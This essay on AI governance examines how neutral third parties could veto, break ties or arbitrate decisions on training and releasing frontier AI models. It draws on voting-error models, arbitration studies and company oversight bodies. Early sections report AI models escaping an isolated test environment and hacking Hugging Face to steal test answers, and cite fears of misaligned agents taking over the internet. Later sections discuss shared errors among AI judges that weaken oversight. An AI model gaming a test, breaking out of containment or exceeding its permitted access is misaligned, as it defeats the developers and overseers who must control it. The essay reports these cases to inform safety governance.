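# Third-party vetoes and tie-breaking over the training and deployment of frontier AI

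## Where deadlocks over frontier models arise and what an outsider can do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do most of that work, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They train and run their models on compute, meaning chips and data centres. Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so in practice the company that built it decides what happens to it.

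A company's safety staff and board, governments, and rival developers whose plans depend on what their competitors do often have a claim to a say in whether a frontier model is trained or deployed. A deadlock occurs when parties who must agree on such a decision do not, and none of them can settle it. One remedy is to give a neutral third party the power to block the model, break the tie or settle the terms. Other fields have long used arbitrators, casting votes and resident supervisors. For frontier AI, most such arrangements are still proposals, and the hardest design question is whether the third party must hold the data, weights or compute, or can do its work while the developer keeps them.

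### The stages of a decision

A developer decides whether to start a training run and whether to continue it. It also decides whether its own staff may use the model, whether to release it to a limited set of customers, and whether to release it generally. After release, the developer can still withdraw the model unless it has published the weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

Companies stopped or held back models at most of these stages in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026), OpenAI paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, then released it to a limited set of users. In September, OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly on hold while the company added new guardrails. Anthropic withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

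Outsiders overlook internal use more easily than any other stage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The company deactivated and encrypted it afterwards. An outsider whose powers began at release would never have had a say over that prototype.

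### Inside a company, and between a company and a government

In February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team wrote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They feared that without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create bioweapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models at the time, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Disputes inside a company usually take this form, with safety staff or a board on one side and management on the other.

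Such a dispute is a deadlock only if the company's rules require a second party's consent. If the chief executive can overrule the safety team, the chief executive's decision settles the matter, though the team can still warn and its members can leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at Anthropic, left in September 2026, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A written safety policy doesn't automatically require a second party's consent. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its own risk policy, and several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face episode may have met that threshold. That judgement was up to OpenAI, which had not confirmed it when the article was written.

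Governments have more power to force an outcome. In the summer of 2026, US officials concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers. Nolan describes the policy behind these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. The dispute ended because the government could compel OpenAI. If a government partner has a right to be consulted or to consent, but no legal power over the developer, the same disagreement can go on indefinitely.

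### Between rivals

Rival developers, and rival states, can deadlock even when they aren't negotiating with each other. Each would slow down if the others did, but none will do so alone, so all of them continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the common name for this situation, but a strict prisoner's dilemma is worse than what many people in the industry describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing *whatever the other does*, so it gains by breaking a promise to slow down even when its rival keeps the promise. If each side would prefer to slow down once it knew the other had, the situation is what game theorists call an assurance game, and the obstacle is mistrust.

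In a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the behaviour of two racing players depends on the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. Depending on these values, both players pause, both race, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints, or both prefer to pause but fear that the rival will cheat. An outsider who can credibly report that the rival has slowed may be enough to remove that fear. If a player would race regardless, a report won't change its behaviour, and somebody has to be able to penalise it for racing.

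The clearest evidence that people at the laboratories see themselves in this position is *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that employees of frontier companies published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and asked only that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the whole field.

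An early version of the open letter had 1,171 signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counted 1,224 a day after the letter was published, and Willison later gave 1,324. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Signers were a small share of the workforce, at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff totals from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, so their staff were not defying management by signing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported.

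The signers agreed that they wanted the tools, but agreed much less on what the tools should be. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing them voluntarily before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would begin with more openness at home about training runs and internal use. Outside experts told Nolan that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can be used to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, which is roughly what a third party would do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the text understated the danger and asked how oversight would solve the problem at all.

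In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote a letter calling on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). On 12 September, the head of one of the laboratories published an essay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack made him fear that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of misaligned agents (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend) might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He stated explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

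His plan had three steps:

1. Each company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as they can verify compliance.

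Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) makes the distinction that matters for a deadlock. The evaluators bind only the company that makes the promise, while the other two steps are demands that would also bind its competitors.

The other laboratory leaders replied within about a day. Altman agreed, promised to admit evaluators as well, and added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and pointed to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Musk wrote "Dario is right," but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Amodei wanted to control the pace of development, while Musk's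 version would act only at release, so they disagreed about the stage at which an outsider should be able to intervene.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but did not want a handful of entities in control. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". The investor David Sacks asked why companies that wanted to slow down did not simply do so. His point holds for short pauses, since OpenAI had just chosen to delay GPT-6 Astra. But a two-week pause costs a company far less than the year or two Amodei had in mind.

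The governments were less receptive. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw an attempt to hold back China's AI development. By November, Amodei (2026) had reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He was now proposing legislation on the pace of the industry as a whole.

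### A running example

The terms for what an outsider can do are easiest to distinguish through a hypothetical case. A developer has trained a model and wants to release it to the public. A government partner has tested the model under an agreement with the developer and objects to the release, because its testers got the model to help plan an attack on a power grid and they think the safeguards are too weak. The developer's staff have seen the same results and think the safeguards are adequate. Neither side can overrule the other, so they call in a neutral body and give it thirty days.

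What happens next depends on the power they have given it.

| Power | What the neutral body can do |
|---|---|
| Veto: the power to prevent an action, without the power to order one | It can forbid the release. If it does not, the developer may go ahead (unless the partner has a veto of its own), but nobody has ordered it to. |
| Casting vote: a vote that counts only when the other parties are tied, and then decides | The developer votes for release and the partner against, so the body's vote settles the matter. Had the two agreed, it would have had no vote. |
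| Arbitration: a procedure in which an outsider hears both sides and gives a decision they have agreed in advance to accept | It can choose a side or, if the agreement allows, set terms: vetted customers only for ninety days, say, and general release after a second test. |
| Mediation: a procedure in which an outsider can recommend a settlement but cannot impose it | It can propose the same ninety days. Either side can refuse. |

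If the thirty days run out before the body decides, perhaps because the developer handed over its test results late, the default outcome determines whether the model proceeds or waits. Every delay benefits the developer if the default is to proceed, and the partner if the default is to wait. The default also affects the talks before the deadline, because the side it favours can get its way by refusing to settle. In mediation, where no one can impose an answer, the default may matter more than the mediator.

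If the body vetoes a release in time, the developer still has the weights and the chips, so it can physically release the model anyway. Only a contract, a law or the risk to its reputation might stop it. The body lacks custody, which is physical or cryptographic control of data, weights, keys or compute that prevents anyone from using the system without the holder. The developer could give it custody by, for instance, keeping the only usable copy of the weights encrypted and giving the neutral body a key share, one part of a secret key that is useless alone. Nobody could then run the model unless the body supplied its part. Custody does not by itself give the body a veto, because a custodian may have no discretion over when to use its key share.

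### Looking, warning and stopping

The neutral body in the example needs a right to look before it can decide anything. This right lets it read the test results, question staff and perhaps run its own tests. A right to warn lets it tell the developer, the government or the public what it found. A right to stop, or stop authority, lets it halt listed actions, such as a training run or a release.

Most outside bodies in 2026 have only the right to look and warn. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a supervisor with stop authority, says that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". The embedded evaluators fit that description. Their task is to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, even their right to look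 has turned out narrower than the phrase "employee-like access" suggested. Amodei's chosen precedent for them is the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political scientist David Karpf objects, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not change the division of powers. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls work and reports to a committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure that problems get fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI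 firms should police themselves.

A right to stop a model exists both as a proposal and in practice. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for US legislation that would let a government agency block or pull models that pose unacceptable risk, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. Export controls have already taken Fable 5 offline. But the US government holds that power, and it is a party to disputes like the one over GPT-5.6.

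## Choosing between a veto, a casting vote and arbitration

Suppose a release in the running example needs both the developer and the government partner to agree. A neutral body could join them with either a casting vote or a veto. If it has a veto, all three must consent to the release.

A casting vote between two parties gives the same results as a two-of-three majority, because in both cases the third vote matters only when the first two parties disagree, and then it decides the outcome. The holder of a casting vote has less work because it needs to review only disputed models, but it may never examine a model that both parties have wrongly judged safe. A full member of a panel of three would still lose the vote on such a model, but it would have examined the model and could warn the others.

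### How often each rule goes wrong

A rule can fail by allowing a dangerous model to be released or by blocking a safe one. This comparison treats the developer, the partner and the neutral body as three judges who err independently. Each calls a dangerous model safe 10% of the time and a safe model dangerous 20% of the time. These error rates are invented, but the order of the last three rows in the table doesn't depend on them.

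| Whose consent a release needs | Dangerous model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 20% |
| Two of three (a casting vote) | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Both of two parties, with no third | 1% | 36% |
| All three (a third veto) | 0.1% | 48.8% |

If all three judges must consent, a dangerous model gets out only when all three miss the danger (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%), and a safe model gets out only when all three recognise it as safe (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%). Under majority rule, a dangerous model gets out if exactly two judges miss the danger (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. A safe model is blocked if exactly two judges fail to recognise it as safe (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or all three do (0.2³ = 0.8%), so it gets out 89.6% of the time.

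Giving a neutral body a casting vote leads to more dangerous releases than giving each party a veto, because the body will sometimes side with the developer against a partner who was right to object. But far fewer safe models are blocked.

The last three rules all release a model that every judge calls safe and block a model that at least two judges call dangerous. They differ only when two judges call a model safe and one calls it dangerous. That split is about 14 times as likely for a safe model (38.4%) as for a dangerous one (2.7%). If one model in ten is dangerous overall, about one in 130 of the models with that split is dangerous. Majority rule is then the better choice unless releasing a dangerous model does more than about 128 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

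The harm may well fall below that ratio for a model whose worst realistic misuse is petty fraud, but it is probably far above the ratio for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, if blocking that model means losing a few months of sales. So a sensible arrangement could give the neutral body a veto over a short written list of catastrophic dangers and a casting vote over everything else.

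The table assumes that judges vote according to their own evidence, but a rule that requires everyone's consent gives them a reason not to. A judge's consent matters only when both of the others have consented, so a judge with a bad test result may decide that two other teams are unlikely both to be wrong, and consent anyway. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled juries that reason this way and showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can produce high rates of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal. Conviction in their model corresponds to release here. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), which tested groups of three or six people in a laboratory, many subjects did vote to convict against their own information under the unanimity rule, although group verdicts departed from the theory. Requiring each judge to publish its test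 results with its vote would at least make it explain a consent that contradicted them.

### When the judges make the same mistakes

Judges of frontier models are unlikely to make independent errors, because they often read the same test results from the developer and rely on the same public benchmarks. If none of the available tests reveals a dangerous capability, every judge will miss it.

Suppose all three judges miss the same 5% of dangerous models and err independently on the rest, with each judge still missing 10% overall. A dangerous model now gets past all three judges 5.0% of the time, fifty times as often as before, and past a two-of-three majority 5.8% of the time. The third veto therefore adds almost no safety, yet if false alarms are still independent, the three vetoes together block 48.8% of safe models. Shared false alarms would lower that share, to 20% if the judges always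 objected to the same safe models.

The best measurements of shared error come from panels of AI models, which evaluators use to grade other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. By a formula from survey statistics, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and three such judges would be equivalent to 1.7. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one pair in the 1,000. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the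 time.

People's errors seem to be less correlated than AI models' errors. Kohli's equivalent figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of items, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three AI models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, when 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three forecasters as correlated as those models count as 1.2 independent ones, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1. Neither comparison involved expert teams judging a dangerous model, and people who have all read the same file may be much less independent than forecasters who have not.

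A neutral body that uses one AI model to grade another may not get a more independent check by choosing a more capable grader. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as their capabilities rose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the body gains the least independence when it grades a developer's model with another of that developer's models.

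Checking how often pairs of judges err together is not enough either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a proof that correlations between pairs do not determine how often the whole panel is wrong at once. It also points out that a panel by itself cannot catch an error that all its members endorse. A neutral body adds most when it runs tests that the other two did not.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence if somebody may have bought or pressured the judges, because a captured panel and an honest panel with a clear case both produce unanimous verdicts. *When Consensus Acquits* shows theoretically that the best rule can then be to acquit a defendant whom every judge convicts, as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, did. For a model release, the equivalent would be to treat unanimous approval by judges who depend on the developer as a reason to review the release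 again.

### Many actors who can each act alone, or each block

Rival developers are in a different position, because each can release a model of a given kind without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one party can act alone, the action is taken too often, even if everyone means well.

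In one model, each of *N* actors estimates the value of an initiative as its true value *V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When *V* is negative, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead by mistake is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. The probability that someone goes ahead rises to about 50% with four actors and 58% with five, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. For example, in the 1970s only a few governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept the secret. The staff of one American magazine, who thought that secrecy was feeding the Cold War, worked out the mechanism and published it.

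For frontier AI, the curse is worst when a release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes weights. The model of the curse also leaves out self-interest. Developers earn money and prestige by releasing AI systems, which gives them a further reason to release.

The same mathematics applies in reverse when each actor can block an initiative. The most pessimistic actor then decides, so good initiatives can fail. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They accept that some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. With the error rates in the table above, five actors with separate vetoes would block 67% of safe models, and ten would block 89%. An international body that gave every member state a veto would allow very few releases.

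Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should hold back, or refrain from blocking, just often enough to cancel the bias. Each actor can require a higher estimate before it acts. With the same spread of errors, and true values that vary around zero, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Alternatively, the actors can take a majority vote and obey it. A majority vote effectively follows the middle estimate, so one very optimistic or pessimistic judge has little effect, and in their simulations it came close to the best achievable result. Even letting the tallest actor decide removes the group's bias, because height is unrelated to optimism. A single arbitrator would remove it for the same reason, but everyone would then be bound by that arbitrator's mistakes.

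A vote helps only if the actors respect the result. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that can each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to be bound by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues think there is a case for excluding the fifth nation from the vote. A developer that reserves the right to ignore a verdict is in the same position.

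The main objection to deferring to the group comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether deferring to the group would have made history better, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, starts from that concession. Bostrom and colleagues' answer is that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may already have had so much deference that the curse happened to offset it. Neither point settles the matter for every field. But many of the celebrated cases concern publishing information or ideas, and a frontier developer has commercial reasons to act alone that Ellsberg did not have.

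### Letting the outsider set the terms

A vote can only produce a yes or a no, but a dispute over a release often has many possible answers. The parties can bargain over how long the model stays with vetted customers, which safeguards it must have, who retests it and how much compute the next training run may use. Other choices are harder to split. A developer either publishes the weights or keeps them, and if a model can give strangers workable instructions for a bioweapon, delaying its wider release is not a good compromise, however long the delay. Voting suits these yes-or-no choices, while arbitration is most useful once everyone accepts that some form of release is tolerable.

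In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may choose any terms. Critics have long feared that arbitrators split the difference, which would reward each side for making an extreme demand and refusing to move before the hearing. To prevent this, Stevens (1966), in *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?*, proposed final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two without changing it. Bloom explains that this rule is meant to lead risk-averse bargainers to make more modest offers, which are worth less if chosen but more likely to be chosen.

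Suppose the developer offers to restrict its model to vetted customers for 30 days, the partner demands 180, and the arbitrator thinks 90 would be right. She would order 90 days in conventional arbitration, but in final-offer arbitration she must choose the nearer offer, which is 30. If the partner had asked for 120, she would have chosen its offer. The partner lost because it asked for too much, and the public got a shorter restriction as a result.

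The outcome of arbitration depends heavily on how well the parties can predict the arbitrator. The economist Vincent Crawford showed that if both sides know exactly what she considers fair, conventional and final-offer arbitration lead to the same settlement, because neither side will accept anything worse. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, studied parties who are unsure. Uncertainty widens the range of deals that both would prefer to a hearing, which ought to help them settle. But the paper also shows that uncertainty drives the final offers apart, so the awards are more extreme when talks fail. The side that fears risk more makes the more moderate offer and wins more often in arbitration, but it gets worse terms in negotiated settlements. In a dispute over a dangerous model, that side may well be the objector, who fears a catastrophe, and this is a serious argument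 against using final-offer arbitration for safety disputes.

Much of the evidence comes from police pay disputes in New Jersey. From 1978, unresolved disputes went to final-offer arbitration unless both sides chose the conventional kind. *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1983) found that unions won between about two-thirds and three-quarters of the final-offer cases in the first three years. The arbitrators appeared to apply the same standards under both systems, and the unions won because they asked for less. In 1979 and 1980 the average final-offer award was lower than the average conventional one (8.1% against 8.3% in 1980), and the awards varied less. A neutral body's win–loss record is therefore weak evidence of whether it is fair. *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1986), which used practising arbitrators' decisions in 25 hypothetical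 cases, also found no substantial difference in standards between the two systems.

Researchers disagree about how far conventional arbitrators split the difference between the two sides' offers. Bloom, in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, found that they tended to, and saw virtually no sign that they consulted the facts systematically. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that arbitrators weighed both the offers and the facts, and relied more on the facts when the offers were far apart. On their evidence, an extreme demand has some influence, but that influence shrinks as the demand gets more extreme.

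In 1996 New Jersey replaced final-offer arbitration with conventional arbitration as the default. To compare the two, *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* (Kong, Silveira and Tang) estimates how the parties behaved under the old system and simulates the later cases as if it had continued. The gap between the two sides' offers was more than twice as wide under conventional arbitration, where an exaggerated demand carries no direct penalty. Offers under the final-offer system also gave the arbitrator information that was more than twice as precise. Conventional awards still came closer to the wage that the paper's model treats as ideal, with an average squared error of 0.06 against 0.21, because the arbitrator could use what she knew without having to pick one of two offers.

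Stevens hoped that final-offer arbitration would lead to more settlements, but this remains unproven. In laboratory experiments, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1992) found that bargainers failed to agree at least as often under it as under conventional arbitration. Bazerman and Farber discuss field evidence of much higher settlement rates under final-offer arbitration, but the places that adopt it may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Kong and colleagues found little difference in how often New Jersey's disputes went to arbitration before and after 1996.

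As in these cases, the developer of a frontier model knows far more about it than the arbitrator does, which favours final offers. Australia made final offers the default for disputes between digital platforms and news outlets in 2021, partly to discourage inflated claims. But Kong and colleagues' simulations suggest that conventional arbitration tends to do better when everyone is very uncertain, because final offers then lie far apart and the arbitrator has to choose between extremes. Uncertainty about frontier models is high, and a bad award could do far more harm than a misjudged pay rise. Conventional arbitration therefore looks like the better starting point, with a minimum level of safeguards that the arbitrator may not go below. Final offers could still settle narrower points, such as who pays for a retest.

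### What happens if nobody decides

A right to veto and a requirement of consent differ only when someone doesn't answer. Silence counts as consent under a veto rule and as refusal under a consent rule. In the earlier example of three independent judges, any of whom can block a release, suppose that the neutral body misses its deadline in one case out of four. Under a veto rule, a dangerous model gets out 0.33% of the time and the three block 45.6% of safe models. Under a consent rule, the rate of dangerous releases is lower by a factor of more than four, at 0.08%, but the three block 61.6% of safe models.

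The default also changes what the parties agree to before the deadline. In John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, which Kong and colleagues draw on, a party gets a better deal when it has a better outcome to fall back on if the talks fail. In the simplest version, each side gets the value of its fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

Suppose a settlement is worth 120 points in total to the developer and the partner, who can shift points between them by changing its terms. If silence means release, the developer's fallback is worth 80 points and the partner's is worth nothing. An agreement adds 40 points, and splitting those equally leaves the developer with 100 and the partner with 20. If silence means waiting, the fallbacks are reversed, and the developer ends up with 20 and the partner with 100, even though the model and the test results are the same.

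Delay benefits whichever side is favoured by the default, meaning the outcome that applies if no decision is made. Starting the deadline only when the developer has handed over a complete file removes the developer's advantage from delay, and limiting extensions reduces the objector's. If the parties have agreed to arbitration as the last step, the default is whatever award they expect, so neither side can win just by delaying.

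Waiting is the natural default for publishing weights because publication, unlike delay, can't be reversed. Some proposals would build the same default into hardware, using chips whose permission to run expires unless someone renews it. The decision is harder for a neutral body that wants to withdraw a model hospitals already use, because withdrawing it can also cause harm.

### A proposal for protected vetoes

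*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI governance lacks a legally protected power to refuse. The paper is about the military use of AI research, mostly at universities. It argues that ethics reviews produce plenty of knowledge about risks but no authority to act on it. Responsibility is spread so thinly that everyone involved can deny it, and an institution that turns down military money falls behind one that accepts it.

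The proposed remedy is a veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication. Only listed dangers would trigger it, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. In the sample charter, a committee of researchers, ethicists, a lawyer and representatives of affected communities has 30 days to decide, and needs five of its eight votes to block. It must give written reasons, and researchers can appeal. The committee may approve a deployment, require changes or refuse it, so its powers go beyond a strict veto.

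The committee's voting rule is better than the word "veto" suggests, because it pools eight opinions before the committee casts a single veto. If the eight members had the error rates used earlier and erred independently, they would let through 0.5% of dangerous projects and block 1.0% of safe ones. Every rule for three judges blocks far more safe models than that, and only the rule that all three must consent lets out fewer dangerous ones. But independence is doubtful, because in the proposed procedure for grants and licences, the members all work from a risk memo written by the university's own administrators, and the office that arranges a licence may also write the memo on it.

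Sahoo and colleagues support their case with a small mathematical model, but the model assumes that a veto works. Without a veto, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce shrinks as more actors join the chain. With their default values and six actors, that share is about 13%, and competing institutions settle on a restraint level of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a veto, the equations set enforceability to 100% and restraint to whatever level the veto requires. The model therefore can't show whether anyone would obey a veto, which is the real difficulty.

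The precedents are more useful, but they suggest that a veto depends on someone being able to enforce it, which the proposal plays down. Review boards for medical research can stop a study because US federal rules and funding stand behind them. Export controls work through government licences and criminal penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report, but it must refer violations to the Security Council, where powerful states can shield themselves and their allies, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. They still argue that universities, funders and online repositories could introduce vetoes without any new government authority. That may be true of a university that licenses its research to others and can write restrictions into the contract, but a frontier developer that trains a model with its own money and runs it on its own chips needs no such licence.

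A weakness of the proposed procedure for accepting defence grants is that the university may take the money if the committee fails to decide within 30 days. This gives anyone who wants the grant a reason to keep the committee short of time, information or members. It also means that a committee split four to four cannot block the grant.

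## Appointing and paying a neutral third party

The developer and the government partner in the running example have agreed to let a neutral body settle their dispute within thirty days, but they have not agreed on its members. They also have to decide who pays the members, how long they serve, who can dismiss them and what other work they may do. The developer has an advantage in most of these choices because it has the money, and because the people who know how to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026).

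### Agreeing on a name

If each side may nominate candidates and reject the other's without limit, the side that the default favours can reject every name until the thirty days are over. Commercial arbitration services often avoid this by sending both sides a list, from which each strikes some names and ranks the rest. If the list has five names and each side may strike two, at least one always remains, so the developer can remove the two candidates it trusts least but can't prevent an appointment. Whoever draws up the list has a good deal of power, so this should be done by a court or a standing arbitration institution that neither side funds.

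Alternatively, each side can appoint one member and let those two pick a chair. The two members may then deadlock over the chair, so the agreement has to name somebody who will appoint one if they miss a set date. Arbitration between states often uses the same safeguard.

An arbitrator whom either side can reject has a reason to be fair to both, because she needs both to accept her to get further work. An evaluator hired by the developer alone has to satisfy only the developer. Short renewable terms cause a similar problem, since whoever renews the term can punish an unwelcome decision. A single non-renewable term of, say, six years, with dismissal only for listed kinds of misconduct, avoids that, though it means keeping a weak appointee for longer.

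Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a quick way to test a supervisor's independence, by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension. They cite NASA, which has a separate team check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. The team has its own managers, budget and technical staff, because NASA doesn't consider any one kind of independence enough.

### Three bodies that companies have created

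A body can have power over who runs a company but none over a particular model. The table applies that distinction to three bodies that frontier developers set up. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Power over board seats | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No direct power, but the directors it elects can overrule management |
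| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, on the terms of October 2025 | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | None | Can halt a release or require safeguards |
| The Microsoft–OpenAI expert panel, on the terms of October 2025 | The companies did not announce this | None | None |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trust remained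 in place after Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026. Its single share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with Anthropic, for one-year terms. No outsider nominates trustees, and no published rule lets an outsider reject one. Trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors, according to Anthropic's announcement that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined in July 2026. The rules for dismissing a trustee would be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in October 2026, when the blogger loops (2026) described the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

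The ban on holding equity doesn't cover future jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no sign that Cuéllar acted improperly as a trustee, but trustees who might want such a job have an incentive to stay on good terms with management. Barring trustees from working for the company for several years after they leave would remove most of that incentive.

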